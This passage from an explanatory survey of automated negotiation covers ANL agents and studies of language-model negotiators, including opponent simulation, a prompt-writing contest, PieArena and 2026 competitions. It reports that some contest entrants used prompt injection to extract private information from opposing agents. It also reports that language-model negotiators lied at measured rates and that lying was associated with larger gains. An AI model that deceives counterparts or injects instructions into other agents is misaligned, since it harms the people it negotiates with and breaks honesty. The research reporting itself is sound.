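Refusals are harder to fake than offers. After the false offers, the clinic's model estimates that a deal of €20,000, six weeks and one year is worth 0.78 to the supplier, compared with 0.46 for the target. The clinic can test the model by proposing this deal. If the supplier refuses it but still asks for the target, either the supplier is inconsistent or the model is wrong. To keep up the pretence, the supplier would have to accept a deal that is actually worth only 0.40 to it. Frequency models don't use this evidence because they count only what the opponent proposes.

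An agent can also restrict what its model decides. HardHeaded used its model only to choose among offers that were worth about the same to it, so false evidence could make it choose the wrong offer but could not make it ask for less. An agent that does this gives up the larger gains from estimating the opponent's limit.

Finally, an agent can switch to a fixed strategy when its model keeps making wrong predictions, such as when the opponent refuses several deals that the model rates highly. MiCRO is one candidate because it ignores what the offers contain, but an opponent that plays inconsistently can still mislead it with false concessions. A strategy that bases its concessions only on elapsed time is unaffected by false offers, but an opponent that recognises the schedule can wait for the last concession.

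## Whether the findings hold for language-model negotiators

Agents in the ANL exchange only structured offers, whereas large language models can bargain in ordinary sentences. Companies have begun to use AI agents to negotiate real deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among those that use them for supplier contracts. The designer of a language-model negotiator usually writes a prompt, a set of plain-language instructions, instead of programming a concession curve and an acceptance rule as an ANL entrant would.

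### What changes when agents use words

Messages can reveal information that offers would not. If the clinic mentions that its old ultrasound machine is about to fail, the supplier learns how much fast delivery matters before either side has named a price. But a false message is less risky than a false offer, because the opponent might accept the offer. The supplier's decoys in the earlier example had to be deals it was willing to accept, while within a single session it could invent a rival buyer without that risk. Messages can also flatter, threaten or persuade, and neither a frequency model nor MiCRO uses them as input.

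Sessions are also much shorter, with six rounds or ten turns in the experiments below, compared with thousands of offers in many ANL sessions. In ten turns, each side makes at most five offers, so a frequency model has little data and MiCRO stays near the top of its list.

A language model's strategy is also harder to inspect. Anyone who reads ChargingBoul's formulas can calculate its target at any moment. An instruction such as "be firm but fair" does not specify a numerical target, and two language models may interpret it differently. Researchers have to measure a prompt's effects because they cannot derive them the way de Jonge did for MiCRO.

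### No prompt is best against every opponent

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that even when agents can talk, no strategy is a best response to every opponent in the two language games they study. For any strategy, they construct an opponent that accepts a reasonable offer only if it comes with the message that strategy is least likely to send. If there are 1,000 possible messages, the strategy earns at most a thousandth of what the best response would earn. Real negotiators don't make acceptance depend on one exact message, so the proof doesn't show how much the choice of strategy matters in practice.

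Liu and colleagues tested seven prompts for language models in a game between a buyer and a seller. They paired every prompt with every other, and none was consistently the best. The prompts told the model to be cunning and insulting, feign desperation, be rational, insist on fairness, play tit-for-tat, react emotionally, or list five strategies and choose one.

The models also adapted poorly over repeated sessions. Two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 sessions with each pair of prompts and could consult the history of earlier sessions. In most pairings, the average reward was about the same in the last five sessions as in the first five.

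*LLM Rationalis?* compares four leading language models with people and finds a similar rigidity in the models. The comparison includes six scenarios in which one side had more power. The models opened at the extremes of the range of possible agreements and aimed for fixed points whatever their leverage, while people adjusted to the situation and inferred the opponent's position.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), by contrast, language models traded conservatively. The study compared 216 people, several frontier models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same multiplayer bargaining games. The models and the people earned similar totals. The Bayesian agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected. Their success suggests that an explicit statistical method can still beat a general-purpose language model at a well-defined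 bargaining task. The two studies used different games, which may explain why the language models were bold in one and cautious in the other.

### Simulating the opponent before each move

Liu and colleagues try to make a language model adapt without retraining it. They start from fictitious play, a method from 1951 for repeated games. The agent counts how often its opponent has made each move and treats these frequencies as probabilities for the next session. If the opponent has made move b in k of the past t − 1 sessions, the agent's belief is

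π̂(b) = k / (t − 1)

The agent then picks its best response to this belief. In the example with deals A and C, if the opponent had accepted A at the deadline in four of ten sessions, the agent would estimate p at 0.4. That is above 1/3, so the agent would insist on A.

The "smooth" version of the method makes the agent harder to exploit by adding random noise to the expected rewards before the agent chooses. The noise shrinks over time. Over T sessions, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy grows no faster than √T, so its average shortfall per session tends towards zero. However, this comparison takes the opponent's moves as given, so it leaves out the danger that yielding now will teach an opponent to hold out later, as in the earlier example with ten sessions.

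Counting moves does not work for conversation, because people and models rarely repeat a message word for word. The agent therefore uses a second language model to imitate the opponent. On each of its turns, it goes through these steps:

1. It reviews the earlier sessions and the current one, thinks of several different strategies (five by default), and writes a candidate message and offer for each.
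2. For each candidate, the second model summarises how the opponent has behaved so far and replies in the opponent's place.
3. The agent's own model answers that reply, and the two continue until the simulated session ends in a deal or a breakdown.
4. The agent compares the simulated rewards and sends the candidate with the highest one.

After the real opponent replies, the agent repeats the whole process with the longer history. Errors in the simulation can add up over the remaining turns. Suppose that the opponent has four turns left, and that the simulated and real probabilities of its replies differ by at most 0.05 each time (in total variation distance). The estimated value of a candidate can then be wrong by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can lose up to twice that by choosing the wrong candidate, since it may overrate one and underrate another. (The paper's bound on this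 loss omits the factor of two.)

### Assuming the best when unsure

Liu and colleagues prompt the model that simulates the opponent to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the agent when it is unsure how the opponent would respond. They took this idea from reinforcement learning, where optimism makes a program more likely to try actions whose results are still unknown.

With deals A and C, an optimistic simulation would predict in the first session that the opponent will accept A, so the agent would insist on A. If the opponent refused, the refusal would become part of the history, and later simulations could predict another. Optimism thus leads the agent to run tests that improve its results over many sessions. In a single session, or the last of a series, the agent has no later session in which to make up for what it loses in a failed test, so the same optimism can be a mistake.

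The experiments compare ways of producing and judging candidates, but they do not isolate the effect of this instruction. The instruction also depends on the language model's own estimate of its uncertainty. An overconfident model would explore too little, and one that never became confident would keep making demands that its opponent had already refused.

### How much simulation gained

In the buyer-seller game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, so the two sides had 20 to divide. In the resource exchange game, each agent held 25 units of a resource worth 0.5 per unit to itself and 2.5 to the other agent, and five units of a resource with those values reversed. If they swapped all the units they valued less, each would gain 50. A session lasted up to ten turns, and the agent under test always had the less favourable place in the turn order.

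The table shows how much each method changed the reward of three models, compared with an ordinary prompt, when they played the buyer-seller game against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper does not state the unit of these gains, so they are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

| Method | Claude, buyer | Claude, seller | Qwen, buyer | Qwen, seller | Llama, buyer | Llama, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
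| Longer reasoning | +2.02 | −1.47 | −0.42 | +11.18 | – | – |
| Several candidates, judged without simulation | +0.68 | +2.06 | +4.06 | +18.10 | −1.82 | +10.64 |
| Simulation inside a single response | +0.04 | +1.36 | +2.58 | +11.12 | +0.30 | +5.28 |
| Separate opponent model, no brainstorming | −1.16 | +2.78 | +1.60 | +11.62 | −1.78 | −1.28 |
| Full method | +3.02 | +2.80 | +10.04 | +18.54 | +4.80 | +14.74 |

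The full method came first in every column, and in five of six comparisons in the resource exchange game. Its lead was not always meaningful, because the margins of error were about one to three points. For Qwen as seller, judging the candidates without simulation did almost as well. Brainstorming was important for both Qwen and Llama, because without it the candidates were too similar for even a good simulation to help much.

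The method also improved Gemini's results by 4.1 to 6.9 points against opponents that ran on Claude, Qwen and Llama. It outperformed three other kinds of adaptive agent. One used a critic's advice after each session, another retrieved useful past experiences, and the third tried to infer private information such as the seller's cost. The gains persisted when the opponent's cost or budget changed every session, which suggests that the agent had learned something about behaviour, not just memorised a price. The 2022 ANL required the same kind of knowledge.

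Simulation takes a lot of computation. With four candidates, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) as with an ordinary prompt, and gained 12.1 points. With ten candidates, it used about 29 times as many and gained 12.7 points. The agent can run the simulations in parallel, so the delay need not grow as much as the token use.

### Warm agents and tough agents

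The largest contest between language-model negotiators so far used single meetings, unlike the repeated meetings Liu and colleagues studied. For this contest, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for the agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in their results came mainly from the prompts.

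The contest consisted of 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, 197 people entered agents, and every agent met every other twice in each of three exercises. In one exercise, the agents negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two, a rental contract and an employment contract, covered several issues and allowed the two sides to trade concessions. The organisers scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the value both sides created, the impression the agent left on its counterpart, and the number of messages it needed.

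Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance, and a prompt could score high on both. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being forceful and pressing one's own interests.

Across all sessions, warmer agents earned more for themselves and created more joint value because they reached agreement more often. Among sessions that ended in a deal, however, warmer agents earned fewer points in the multi-issue exercises, while dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents were also wordier and failed to reach a deal more often.

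A tough agent can score more per deal than a warm one but less per session, because it reaches fewer deals. In the exercises with several issues, an agent received 500 points if there was no deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its sessions and averages 2,000 points in them, while a tough agent reaches one in 70 per cent and averages 2,300. The warm agent then averages 1,850 points across all its sessions, and the tough one 1,760. In the 2022 league, MiCRO had the same problem as the tough agent.

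The study does not prove that warmth causes better results. Entrants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have written better instructions in other ways. GPT-4o-mini may also respond to friendliness more than other models would, and a conventional agent such as HardHeaded would not respond to it at all.

The result also does not favour agents that simply give in. According to MIT Sloan, an agent called Therapist 2.0 was instructed to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. The Art of the Deal, an agent instructed to be ruthless and disregard fairness, claimed little value because other agents kept walking away.

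The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by reasoning step by step about its role, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a prompt of this design that also told the agent to assess the other side's likely priorities, compare several strategies and keep its reasoning hidden. That agent earned the most points in the exercises with several issues and made the second-best impression of all entrants. Its assessment of the other side is in effect a preference model, written in words before the first offer, but the contest did not test how much this assessment contributed. Some entrants also used prompt injection, sending messages that exploit a language model's tendency to follow instructions and can make an agent reveal private information. This tactic has no equivalent in a protocol limited to offers.

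### Language models against trained students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with business school students at the end of a negotiation course. It defines the "pie" as the sum of both sides' gains over their reservation values. In the ultrasound scenario, the Nash solution gives the clinic a gain of 0.35 and the supplier 0.40, so the pie is 0.75 and the clinic's share is 47 per cent. The largest possible pie is 0.80. Adding the gains makes sense only if both sides measure them in the same unit, such as money.

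The students took part in 167 sessions across three exercises. The researchers based their main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5 on subsets that balanced the conditions. The negotiators exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds.

| Exercise | Sessions analysed | Students | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job contract, each side paired with its own kind | 23 student pairs, 20 pairs of GPT-5 | 87.4% of the largest possible pie | 96.0% |
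| Property price, student against GPT-5 | 68 | 39.7% of the pie | 60.3% |
| Job contract, student against GPT-5 | 40 | 53.8% of the pie | 46.2% |

GPT-5 clearly outperformed the students in bargaining over a single price. Just before the last exercise, the students received coaching on negotiations with several issues. They then took slightly more than GPT-5, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The results therefore show that a language model can beat trained students in a simple negotiation and match them in a complex one.

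Zhu and colleagues also gave 13 models a "harness", additional software in which one part tracks the negotiation and infers what the other side wants, and another plans the next round. In pairs of identical models, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's result from 80.0 to 90.3 per cent of the largest possible pie. GPT-5's result rose only from 96.0 to 97.0 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. HardHeaded's preference model likewise added little where agents were already reaching efficient deals. Because the harness also plans, the improvement for weaker models cannot be attributed to opponent modelling alone.

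The models could deceive by talking, which most ANL agents cannot do. Language-model judges found lies at rates from about 11 per cent for Grok-4 to 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much more an agent lied than its opponent was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the pie. Agents whose reputation the judges rated worse than their opponents' also took a larger share. Some models lied much more when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6 to 47 per cent, perhaps because its opponent could not check claims about costs or rival offers. These results are associations and depend on the judges' accuracy, but they suggest that deception can help an agent in a single negotiation.

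### Two contests in 2026

Two public contests in 2026 also tested negotiation in words. The first, the GLEE Competition (2026), ran from 1 to 29 August with games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. It grew out of *GLEE*, a benchmark by Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) for testing whether language models behave rationally, how they compare with people, and whether they reach efficient and fair outcomes. In the call for participation, ACL's *GLEE Competition* (2026), the organisers asked for agents that could adapt to other players. The leaderboard ranks each account by its best agent's rating, which shows how well the agent did overall but not which opponents it did well against.

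In ANAC's human-agent league, agents negotiate with people under the alternating offers protocol, with free text added. The *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) let conference participants bargain with AI agents for prizes. For 2026, the *Call for Submissions* (2026) planned an optional first round against language models that imitate people with different personalities, followed by rounds with human negotiators recruited online. Entrants could adapt a language model's prompts or combine conventional bidding, acceptance and opponent-modelling components.

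ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that the first full edition ended on 20 August with separate winners for individual advantage and for how people rated the agents. The closing leaderboard comes from an online tournament, not the final. Closerv22 led with 5,948 points, followed by NegotiatorX with 5,844, and the default agent came last with 2,500. In ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, each of the 24 agents has only 24 sessions. The standard error of Closerv22's average is about 850, which is larger than its lead over any of the next eight agents.

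The recorded times are more informative than the top rankings. Closerv22 took 28 seconds and third-placed NeoNegotiator took 58, but NegotiatorX took only 0.04. That is probably too fast for an agent that consults a large language model, so a conventional program seems to have kept up with agents that used one. NegotiatorX did not run in the official competition because its name broke the rules, so the final could not show whether it would do as well with people.

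### Weak opponents and strong ones

In the 2022 league, the agent with the highest average payoff was not a stable choice once players could switch agents. The language-model experiments partly repeat this pattern. No prompt was best against all the others, and dominant agents gained more from each deal but failed to reach a deal more often. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 clearly led in haggling over price when the models had no harness, but its lead shrank when every model had one, as one would expect if some of its advantage came from weaker opponents.

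Rankings of language-model negotiators cannot settle whether the findings hold. Zhu and colleagues fit a model that gives each negotiator a single skill number and predicts its share of the pie from the difference between the two negotiators' numbers, adjusting for role and speaking order. Like Elo, this model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Shares also ignore the size of the pie: 60 per cent of a pie worth 50 is 30, while half of a pie worth 100 is 50. Vaccaro and colleagues relate results to warmth and dominance across the whole field, so their averages depend on which agents entered, as ANAC's do.

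Opponent simulation has at least been tested against itself. When both sides used it in the resource exchange game, their combined gains were higher than when only one side or neither did. Both sides can gain in that game by finding the right trade, so the result does not show what would happen in a negotiation over price. It also does not show whether another strategy would earn more against opponent simulation than opponent simulation earns against itself. Among the 2022 agents, only MiCRO and SuperAgent passed that test.
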